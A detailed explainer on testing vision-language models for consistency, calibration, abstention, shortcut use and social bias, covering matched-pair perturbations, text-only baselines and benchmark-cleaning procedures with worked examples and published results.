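# How to evaluate reasoning consistency, uncertainty calibration and bias in vision-language models

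## What these tests measure and why accuracy does not show it

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* recommends one such model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for matching product photos to catalogue entries and comparing technical drawings. Developers usually report a model's quality as its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers.

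Two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether their answers contradict each other, whether their stated reasons lead to their answers, how confident they say they are, what they do when the image does not contain the answer, and whether they treat two people alike. Each needs its own test, and the tests are easier to understand if you know roughly how a model produces an answer.

### From image and question to answer

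Most current vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vector for a token is called its embedding. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the question, taking in the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*).

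In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the projector 50 million, and the language model, GLM-5.2, 743 billion. They trained only the projector, whereas most developers train the encoder and the language model together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes another way to join the parts, called cross-attention, in which layers inside the language model draw on the image vectors as they process the text.

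In all these designs, the image is an added input to a system that can already write fluent answers without it. GLM-5.2, for example, still answers when the image patches are removed. Nothing in the computation forces the answer to depend on the image, so a tester has to check whether it does.

The language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the picture shows a faded car, the question asks for its colour, and the model gives "red" 60%, "orange" 30% and "brown" 10%. Drawing at random in those proportions is called sampling. Temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the proportions: the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three colours get 78%, 20% and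 2%, at T = 2 they get 47%, 33% and 19%, and as T approaches zero the top token always wins. (A related setting, top-p, cuts off the unlikely tail before the draw.)

This matters because random sampling alone can make a model give different answers to the same question. At temperature 1, two runs on the faded car name the same colour only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), even though the underlying probabilities are the same in both runs. A tester needs to know how often answers differ when the phrasing stays the same before attributing a difference to a change in phrasing.

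Token probabilities may not measure confidence, even though they look like they do. A 60% probability for "red" is the chance that the model writes "red" next. Only a test can show whether the car is red in 60% of such cases.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. It is ordinary generated text, as the August 2026 blog post *what is reasoning* explains, which the software routes into a separate stream. The final answer then depends on the trace as well as on the image and the question, and the trace can come out differently on every run. The probability of an answer becomes an average over all the traces that the model might have written:

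p(answer | image, question) = Σ p(trace | image, question) × p(answer | image, question, trace)

A single run shows one term of that sum. If the trace ends with "so the car is red", the model will probably put nearly all its probability on "red" in the final answer, even if another answer was almost as likely three sentences earlier.

### What a tester can see

Some developers publish a model's weights, its full set of parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A tester of such an open-weight model can record every token probability, set the temperature, keep the whole trace and inspect the network's internals. Lee and colleagues inspected the internals of GLM-5.2, checking at each layer which patches of a photograph of a dog on grass the model already represented as "dog".

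Many of the strongest models, however, are available to testers only through an interface that the developer runs, which shows much less of their reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, users never receive the raw trace, only a summary written by a different model. On the newer models, the summary is hidden unless users ask for it. Claude Fable 5.2 may refuse if asked to write out its internal reasoning in the answer instead. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and offers a summary on request, although its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how those who host its open-weight model can pass the full text along. Gemini models return an encrypted record and a summary, which can be empty, according to Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese-language guide. A tester who compares a summary with an answer is checking two models,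 and a mismatch could come from either.

Newer models also restrict sampling controls. With reasoning on, GPT-6 models accept no temperature setting and return no token probabilities. Users can turn reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts, and Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 to leave temperature unset.

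Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. An old script that sets the temperature to zero may therefore run to the end while chance still affects the answers, and the tester may report them as repeatable.

A tester can study a closed model only through its behaviour, by changing the image or the question, running the same request many times, reading the answers and asking the model to state its confidence.

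### The properties under test

A model is consistent if its answers do not contradict each other when it is asked logically related questions or the same question repeatedly. If a model answers that the cup is to the left of the plate, it should not also answer that the plate is to the left of the cup. Two answers can be consistent with each other and both be wrong.

The narrower test of reasoning-answer agreement checks only whether the model's answer matches the conclusion reached in its trace. A trace that counts five chairs, followed by the answer "four", fails this test even if the image shows four chairs.

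Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Measuring this requires many answers. A model that states 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives users no idea which answers to check. Testers therefore also measure ranking quality, which is how reliably a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute values.

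Abstention means declining to answer a question because the evidence does not settle it, and false abstention means declining when the evidence does settle it. A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model that declined every question would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable ones.

A shortcut is a cue that often yields the right answer without the perception or reasoning that the question should test. One common source is the language prior, which is how likely a model rates each answer based on text and general knowledge alone. A model can answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana without using the image, and it will usually be right.

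Researchers often use the word "bias" for two different problems, which causes confusion. One is a tilt towards certain answers whatever the evidence, such as answering "yes" too often. The other, social bias, is a systematic difference in a model's output that follows a person's apparent group rather than the relevant facts. A model that answers "yes" too often, but equally so for everyone, has a tilt but no social bias. The two can also coincide, as when a model labels women in hospital photographs "nurse" because that guess was often correct in training. They still need different tests, because detecting a tilt usually takes questions with known answers, whereas social bias can appear where no answer is correct, for instance in the adjectives a model uses to describe a face.

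### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. A construction firm wants a model that counts helmets. Its tester collects 50 photographs of work crews in which everyone wears a helmet, and makes a copy of each with one helmet edited out. Each photograph and its copy form a matched pair, meaning two test cases, or items, that differ in one controlled respect, so that the tester can trace a change in the answer to that difference. For each image, the tester asks how many people are wearing helmets. Models A and B each get 80 of the 100 items right. The tester then asks follow-up questions and adds more pictures.

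| What the tester counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Matched pairs with both answers right, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Items where the helmeted and the bareheaded add up to the number of people, out of 100 | 96 | 74 |
| Traces that end on the same number as the answer, out of 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Stated confidence | 90% on 80 items (72 right), 40% on 20 items (8 right) | 99% on all 100 items (80 right) |
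| Refusals to give a count when a lorry hides part of the crew, out of 20 extra pictures | 17 | 1 |
| Changed answers to "Is this the site manager?" when only the worker's apparent sex changes and the badge stays legible, out of 50 extra pairs | 1 | 12 |

Model A miscounts crowded scenes in both versions of the picture. Model B often takes a shortcut and counts people instead of helmets. As a result, it is right on all 50 originals but only 30 of the 50 copies (60%), which are the pictures a safety inspector cares about. Its overall score depends on how many such pictures the tester happened to include.

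The firm can catch 12 of Model A's 20 mistakes by rechecking the 20 answers with 40% confidence, but it can't use Model B's confidence to choose which answers to recheck.

Published models also differ in this way. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.4% and 81.0% on reasoning questions about scientific charts. When a label was blurred, however, GPT-5.2 answered that it could not read the label 8% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 71% of the time (Oamen, Osei et al., 2026, *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*).

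### How early models answered without the image

Model B's shortcut has been known for years. Visual question answering is the task of answering free-form questions about photographs, and by 2015 it had a popular dataset called VQA. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that many of the dataset's questions could be answered correctly without the photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the people who wrote the questions could see the pictures and tended to ask about an object, such as a clock tower, only when it was there.

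Evening out the answers across the whole dataset would not have fixed this, because the giveaway was in the wording of each question. So Goyal and colleagues balanced the dataset question by question. A worker saw 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer; ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. For 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable picture. (Try finding a banana that is not yellow.)

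The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. A model given only the question text fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. Scoring by pair revealed more than average accuracy did. Another leading model of the time scored 50.3% on the balanced set, but it got both pictures right in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%.

The problem persists in far larger models. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that a high score still mixes answers that came from the image with answers the model could give from the question text. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 with and without images on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. The model scored 71.4% with the images and 63.6% without them, while random guessing would give 26.4%. The images therefore added 7.8 points,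 much less than the 71.4% score alone would suggest.

### The order of work

Testing starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the model reads the same value off a bar however the question is phrased." "The model understands charts" is too vague. The claim determines which items the tester has to build, especially what must differ within each matched pair and what must stay fixed.

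Next, the tester runs the items without their images to get the text-only baseline. This comes before the other tests because an item that a model can answer without its image is a weak test of perception, and replacing such items now is easier than accounting for them later. The tester then runs the tests for shortcuts, consistency, reasoning, confidence, abstention and social bias, as far as the claim requires them and the access allows.

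The tester then scores the answers, which includes deciding who or what grades free-text answers and estimating how much of a difference in scores could be due to chance. The report should give the exact model version, the date and the settings, including how much reasoning the tester allowed. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a later result differs because the model changed or because the test did.

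## Turning a claim about behaviour into test items

A laboratory films droplets falling past a ruler and wants a model to report their speed. The claim to test is that the model uses the scale shown in the image. If it does, the reported speed should double when the ruler is relabelled so that each mark stands for twice the distance and nothing else changes.

Before building any items, the tester lists the other ways a model could arrive at a plausible speed. It could know how fast droplets usually fall, or assume that ruler marks are a millimetre apart because they usually are. If the speed is wrong, the model may have looked at the ruler and misread it, or read it correctly and made a mistake in the conversion. An item is worth building if at least one of these explanations predicts a different answer from the claim.

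Misreading the image is a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested 18 models on images of gauges, clocks and rulers. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right unit for 96.2% of the real photographs but the right value for only 30.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the real photographs of clocks.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models fail because they can't recognise what is in an image or because they default to what they learned in training. It puts solved examples before the question, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 percentage points on images that contradict expectations and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Its weights had not changed, so it could already recognise much of what it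 had been getting wrong.

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About a fifth did not define what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested, as is typical for "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The percentages are less certain than their precision suggests, because a single reviewer judged most of the papers and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people read.

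Even a clearly named benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. A bias test should rank models similarly to other bias tests (convergent validity) and less similarly to tests of something else (discriminant validity). But the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

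### Pairs that should agree and pairs that should differ

For each matched pair, the tester decides in advance whether the one difference should leave the answer unchanged or change it by a known amount. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed this approach from software engineering for CheckList, a kit for testing language models. In CheckList, the first kind of test is an invariance test and the second is a directional expectation test (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023).

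Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, built both kinds for questions about size and speed in video, where the prompt supplies a reference such as the diameter of a ball. Rewriting the reference in another unit, such as 1 cm as 10 mm, should not change the answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B kept the same answer only 13% to 30% of the time. Making the reference ten times larger should make the answer ten times larger too, but across eight models the answer typically became only five to nine times larger.

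A tester needs both tests in which the answer should stay the same and tests in which it should change. A model that always answers "1.5 metres per second" passes every test of the first kind, and a model whose answers vary at random will often pass a test of the second kind if any change counts as a pass.

Pairs like these need no answer key because the tester compares the model's two answers with each other, not with the true speed. A model whose speed estimates are all three times too high will therefore still pass.

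The altered item must still have a correct answer, but it is easy to make a change that leaves it without one. Some of Tan and colleagues' questions also state the distance to the camera, so multiplying only the ball's diameter makes the prompt contradictory. They measure the response as a slope, which is 1 if the answer changes in full proportion and 0 if it does not change. On 90 questions that state the distance, Qwen3-VL-8B had a slope of 0.14 with the contradictory prompts and 0.76 when diameter and distance changed together. The contradictory prompts alone would have wrongly suggested that the model hardly uses the scale.

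### Where the images come from

| Source | Realism | Control over the difference | Telltale traces | Likely in training data? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | High | Low | None from editing | Often, if public | People's time to find and check pairs |
| Edited photographs | High outside the edit | Good if the edit stays local | Often in the altered copy only | The original perhaps, the new copy no | Very low per image, plus checking |
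| Generated images | Fairly high | Good, but generators drift | In both images, if one generator makes both | Unlikely when new | Low per image, plus checking |
| Simulator scenes | Varies | Nearly complete, with exact answers | The same rendered look throughout | Unlikely when new | High to set up, then low |

Two natural photographs always differ in more than one way. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) found that 97% of pixels changed between the paired images of earlier benchmarks. They generated 80 scenes and altered one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin, so that only 8% of pixels changed. They tested 22 models that score how well a caption fits an image. All performed at or below chance, although such models had done well on the earlier benchmarks. Delisle and Perona attribute the earlier success to loosely matched pairs. That is probably part of the explanation, but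 small differences are also harder to see, and their result does not separate the two effects.

Automatic image editing is now cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used an image editor to produce 4,396 altered images from 5,079 attempts in about 17 hours, for roughly 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per image.

However, editing an image leaves traces that models can detect. The strongest model in *SalArt-VQA* (2026) flagged 99.37% of the images that contained visible generation flaws. If only the altered image in each pair has such flaws, a model may be reacting to them and not to the edit. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by putting the unaltered images through the same generator and checks. Memorisation can also distort the comparison. A famous photograph may be in a model's training data without its edited copy, and the model will then do worse on the copy for reasons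 unrelated to the edit. New images avoid this problem until someone publishes them, which is why Bean and colleagues recommend holding some items back.

The choice of source can change the finding. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) combined simulated scenes, laboratory recordings and internet video. Tan and colleagues reused its questions, and in their test the median slope was 0.42 on the internet footage and 0.93 on clips with the background removed. A tester who had only the clips without backgrounds would have concluded that models follow the scale almost perfectly.

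Synthetic images can be easier or harder than real ones, depending on what they show. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much lower on synthetic dials than on real ones (18.3% against 31.5%), but much higher on synthetic straight scales such as rulers (40.0% against 21.9%). Its overall scores of 26.3% on synthetic images and 30.2% on real ones obscure these differences.

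### What people have to check

Delisle and Perona reviewed every edit by hand and threw out 511 of 2,287. They checked that the number of objects was right, that nothing unrelated had appeared, vanished, moved or become fully hidden, that the visible change matched the caption, and that the caption made clear which object it referred to. Edits that added or removed an object failed most often, at 41%.

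Software can do some of this. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that outlines the region meant to change and requires enough change inside it and little outside. A person still has to confirm that the new picture shows the intended content, preferably without being told what that is, since someone who expects a fifth leg is more likely to see one. Wang and colleagues kept an image only if two annotators who did not know the intended answer both chose it. The annotators for *NaturalBench* (2024) could also choose "Unanswerable", which identifies questions that the picture does not answer.

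Annotators can agree with each other because they share the same error, so an answer key needs at least one check that does not rely on whatever produced the key. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, filmed droplets falling past a printed ruler and at first took its marks to be 1 mm apart, when they were 1/16 inch (1.5875 mm) apart. The error was found because the speeds measured from the video differed by 40% on average from the speed that gravity gives a droplet released from 6.6 cm. With the right spacing, the difference fell to 6.7%.

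### How many changes a test needs

Khanbayov and colleagues used these droplets to work out how many different changes a tester must make to learn which inputs a model uses. A droplet's speed is the product of three inputs, *m* × *c* × *φ*, where *m* is the distance the droplet moves between frames in pixels, *c* is the scale in millimetres per pixel, and *φ* is the frame rate. For example, a droplet that moves 24 pixels per frame, at 0.0152 mm per pixel and 2,996 frames per second, travels at about 1.09 metres per second, a typical speed in their recordings.

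They call the rule by which a model turns inputs into an answer its policy, and they consider policies of the form

answer = κ · m^θ₁ · c^θ₂ · φ^θ₃

where κ is a constant and each exponent θ gives how strongly the answer depends on one input. Such a policy is log-linear, because taking logarithms turns it into a weighted sum. Correct use of all three inputs means exponents of (1, 1, 1). A model that ignores the ruler has θ₂ = 0, and one that always gives the same number has (0, 0, 0).

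Now multiply the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃ and divide the new answer by the old one. The constant cancels, and the ratio r satisfies

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃

Each change, or perturbation, therefore yields one linear equation in three unknowns. Stacking the rows of logarithms gives the design matrix U, and the test can be written as log r = Uθ. The table shows the three perturbations at a factor of 2, with the rows of U in units of log 2, and the ratio that each of four policies would produce.

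| Perturbation | Row of U | Uses everything (1, 1, 1) | Ignores the scale (1, 0, 1) | Ignores the frame rate (1, 1, 0) | Constant answer (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the ruler so each mark stands for twice the distance | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Enlarge the whole frame, ruler included | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Double the frame rate stated in the prompt | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

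(Enlarging the frame doubles the pixels the droplet crosses and halves the distance each pixel stands for, so the correct speed stays put.)

Relabelling alone cannot distinguish a model that ignores only the scale from one that always gives the same number, since both produce a ratio of 1. Enlarging alone cannot distinguish a correct model from a constant one, and even relabelling and enlarging together cannot distinguish a correct model from one that ignores the frame rate. Using all three changes gives each policy a different pattern, and the tester can solve for the exponents.

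In general, two policies with exponents θ and θ′ are indistinguishable exactly when U(θ − θ′) = 0. This guarantees that θ = θ′ only when the rank of U, its number of independent rows, equals the number of inputs n. Telling all such policies apart therefore requires at least n perturbations, with n of them linearly independent. Relabelling the ruler by a factor of ten instead of two only rescales the same row of U, so making one perturbation larger can't substitute for adding a different one.

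The paper's slogan, "one perturbation is never enough", applies to the claim that a model uses all of its inputs. Within this family of policies, relabelling alone is enough to test the narrower claim about the scale, because it determines θ₂. If the model fails, however, relabelling can't show whether it ignored just the ruler or the entire video.

### The best score without reading the ruler

Khanbayov and colleagues also asked each model to state the ruler's scale. Each clip came in three versions, in equal numbers, with each mark representing 0.79, 1.59 or 3.18 mm. An answer within 10% counted as right, so a model that gave the same one of these values every time would be right on a third of the clips without reading the ruler.

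Its answers would have the same distribution in all three versions. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the chances that an answer lands within 10% of each of the three true values. No number is within 10% of two of them, so q₁ + q₂ + q₃ is at most 1. Each version makes up a third of the items, so the expected score is (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3, which is at most 1/3. Always answering "1.59 mm" reaches this limit. If the versions are not equally common, the limit is the share of the most common one.

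The 1/3 limit for models that don't read the scale depends on two assumptions. First, the tolerance bands must not overlap, since an answer between two nearby values could otherwise count as right for both. Second, nothing except the scale may reveal which version of the item the model is seeing. For example, if an editing trace appeared only in the relabelled clips, a model could beat 1/3 without reading the scale. The limit applies to every model that doesn't read the scale, and the tester can compute it before running any tests, whereas withholding the images measures how one particular model performs without them.

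### Results on three models

Each model answered 243 items: 27 clips, each in three versions, with three phrasings of the question per version. Three of Gemini's answers were unreadable. The ratios are averages, first with the perturbation at a factor of ½ and then at a factor of 2.

| | Scale stated correctly | Relabelled ruler | Resized frame | Stated frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | all | 0.5, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 2 |
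| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 of 243 | 0.79, 0.81 | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.68, 4.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 240 | 1.61, 1.65 | 1.47, 1.02 | not run |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0 of 243 | 1.06, 1.05 | 0.94, 1.59 | not run |

All three models scored far below 1/3 because they mostly gave answers that are wrong for every version of this ruler. Qwen3-VL answered 1 mm every time, Gemini answered 1 mm on 236 of 240 items, and Qwen2.5-VL mostly answered 0.5 mm. If the marks had been 1 mm apart, as the researchers first believed, Qwen3-VL's identical answers would have scored exactly 1/3. A score well below the limit is therefore no worse a sign than a score at the limit, since a model that never reads the ruler can produce either.

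Khanbayov and colleagues then told each model to ignore the video and always report the scale of the unaltered ruler. All three models did so on all 81 items and scored exactly 1/3, which was higher than when they attempted the task normally.

Even when the researchers supplied the scale as text, no model showed the right pattern, so misreading the ruler does not explain all of the errors. Qwen3-VL came closest. Its median speed estimate doubled when the stated scale doubled, but it also rose by half when the frame was enlarged, although it should have stayed the same. At least part of the problem is in the conversion, or perhaps in the unfamiliar prompt format.

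### Does the theorem apply to real models?

The theorem covers only log-linear policies, and Qwen2.5-VL, the only model that received all three perturbations, does not have one. Halving the ruler's scale implies an exponent of +0.33, and doubling it implies −0.31. No single exponent fits both, so the complete design produced none of the three exponents it was meant to estimate. It is also unclear whether the model over- or under-responds to frame rate, because at a factor of 2 the mean ratio is 4.57 and the median is 1.25, while the correct value is 2. The experiment, which covers only 27 clips from one recording session, shows that the model does not follow the ruler, but relabelling alone would have shown that.

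Some evidence supports the assumption, though. Tan and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the answers of eight models that received the scale as text, over a 10,000-fold range. The curve fitted well, with a median R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) between 0.81 and 0.96. Their prompt told the models to trust the reference even if it looked odd, which may have helped. A tester who wants to rely on the theorem should make each change at no fewer than two sizes and check that the exponents agree. If they don't, the ratios reflect the set of clips as much as the model.

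### Yes/no and multiple-choice items

Most test items have no numerical answer, so there are no ratios or exponents to solve for. The limit on blind scores still applies, because its derivation doesn't assume log-linearity. If "yes" is correct for half of a question's images, a model that ignores the images has an expected score of at most 1/2. With four options that are each correct equally often, the limit is 1/4. The answers have to be balanced for each question separately, as Goyal and colleagues found with VQA.

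The advice to change each input separately also applies here. Each *NaturalBench* group pairs two photographs with two questions, making four items, and the right answer flips when either the photograph or the question changes. A model that gives the same answer to a question for both photographs gets half of the individual items right but never gets a question right for both. A model that says "yes" at random with probability p gets a question right for both photographs with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, and gets all four items right with probability at most 1/16. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 81.6% of individual items right but only 39.6% of complete groups, while people got 92.1% of complete groups right.

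The chance of passing by guessing is higher than 1/16 in some two-by-two designs. In *CompoSET*, a model gives a matching score to each of the four combinations of image and caption, and passes if both correct combinations outscore both wrong ones. Random scores pass in 4 of the 24 possible orderings, or 1/6 of the time, because the comparisons share the same four scores.

Without exponents, a tester also can't tell how much of an input affects the answer. If the answer flips between two photographs, something in the second one affected the answer. The less the photographs differ in other ways, the more confident the tester can be that the flip came from the thing the question asks about.

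## Running the test without the images

The tester deletes the image from each item, keeps the question and any answer options word for word, and collects several answers from several models. An item's text-only accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks without the images. Five models from different companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, each answered every item eight times, giving 40 answers per item.

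One correct answer to a four-option question is weak evidence, because a guess is right a quarter of the time. Repeating the question helps if the model's guesses vary, but a model that favours option C may choose it every time. Other models are less likely to make the same lucky guess.

The tester also has to check that nothing else in the request reveals what the image shows, such as a file named red_car.jpg. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that even naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks they tried. They suspect that models learn a benchmark's patterns, and some of its leaked questions, during training.

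### Three ways to withhold an image

The results depend on whether the tester removes the image without telling the model, removes it and tells the model, or replaces it with a blank or unrelated one.

Asadi and colleagues compared silent and announced removal using GPT-5.1 on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (college subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). For announced removal, they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower than with silent removal on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave the higher score in 23 of 30 subjects and announced removal in five.

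Their explanation is that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but they tested only one model, and the added instruction also asked it to write out its reason, which could have changed its answers too. Whatever the cause, a tester who tells the model the images are missing will probably find fewer items that it can solve without them, so removing the images silently is the better default for screening a benchmark.

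Replacing the image keeps the request in its usual form but also gives the model new evidence. A model shown a grey rectangle may correctly reply that there is nothing to see. If the replacement is another patient's X-ray, the model may read it correctly and still get the question wrong, which can push its score below what it would get from the text alone. Replacement therefore tests whether answers depend on having the right image, but it is a poor measure of how well the model can answer without one.

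### Reading the score against chance

Without images, Yuan and colleagues' five models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams. Random guessing scores about 26.4% on MMMU, so the 51.2% average doesn't mean that text alone is enough to answer half of its questions.

A rough correction assumes that a model either knows the answer from the text or guesses blindly. If it knows a share s of the items and guesses the rest with success rate g, its accuracy is A = s + (1 − s)g, so

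s = (A − g) / (1 − g)

For MMMU, this gives (51.2 − 26.4) / (100 − 26.4), or about 34%. Lee and colleagues measured 63.6% for GLM-5.2 without images, which gives 51%. Real models also rule out some options and guess among the others, so s is only a summary. When one answer is more common than the rest, g should be the score from always giving that answer, as in the limit for blind models derived above.

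Asadi and colleagues' headline figure, the mirage score, is not corrected for chance. It is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. The four models they scored this way (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro) kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the figures for the six benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 questions right without images (47.9%) and scored 76.0% with them, a mirage score of 63%. With four options per question, chance is 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores leaves 22.9 and 51.0, which lowers the mirage score to 45%.

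The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, a set of yes/no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 75% with the scans, random guessing would still get about 50%, or two-thirds of that score. Asadi and colleagues also stress that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On yes/no questions this is almost guaranteed, because a model that starts at 50% can gain at most 50 points.

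Their most striking experiment tests a model without using the ratio above. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had an advantage over the radiologists because it had been trained on this benchmark's question patterns. But the result shows that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray.

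This does not prove that a model ignores an image when it has one. A model that can name a banana's colour from the question alone may still use the photograph when given one, and only changing the image can show whether it does. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

### Filtering out the solvable items

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning procedure, B-Clean, for comparing a chosen group of models on an existing benchmark:

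1. Run every model in the group on the whole benchmark with the images silently removed, and list the questions each one gets right.
2. Delete every question that appears on at least one list.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, then delete whatever else it can answer.
4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

They applied it to three models, skipping the third step. The accuracies are with images, before and after cleaning.

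| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but they were then separated by only about five questions on one benchmark and ten on the other, gaps that chance could easily produce. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative than the new order.

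Cleaning removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, and a good part of that was probably due to lucky guesses. If three models guessed randomly and independently among four options, all three would miss a given question with probability (3/4)³, or 42%, so the procedure would delete 58% of the questions. With ten such models, it would delete 94%. So the surviving set depends on how many models are used as well as which ones. One wrong answer without the image is also weak evidence that a model couldn't have guessed the right one.

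The filter also changes what a score means. Every participating model answered the remaining questions wrong without the image, so one that ignores the image and repeats its earlier answers scores zero, not the 20% expected from guessing among MicroVQA's five options. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below 20% on the cleaned MicroVQA. A model tested later has an unfair advantage because the test still includes any questions that it alone can answer from text. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the cleaning.

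Yuan and colleagues' rule is less sensitive to lucky guesses. They pool all 40 answers to each item and delete a yes/no item if more than 80% are correct, or any other item if more than 50% are. This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7%. If five models each guessed at random among four options and repeated that guess every time, this rule would delete about 10% of the items, whereas B-Clean's would delete 76%.

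The drawback is that some items solvable without the image stay in. If one model always answers an item correctly without the image and the other four guess, their average accuracy is about 40%, which is below the threshold. Most of the five models are also among the smaller ones their makers offer, and a larger model may know more of the answers.

Two further filters removed items that nearly every model gets right and items with faulty answer keys, leaving 7,262 items. The ranking of 27 models barely changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order). This is compatible with the swaps under B-Clean because the 27 models range from very weak to very strong, so a few neighbours can swap ranks without much effect on the correlation. Cleaning seems to matter most when models are close, which is also when people most want a benchmark to separate them.

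### Describing an image that isn't there

Text-only accuracy measures whether a model can answer without the image, but not whether it detects that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0 to test the latter. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, and all of them refer to an image that the model never receives. One asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray".

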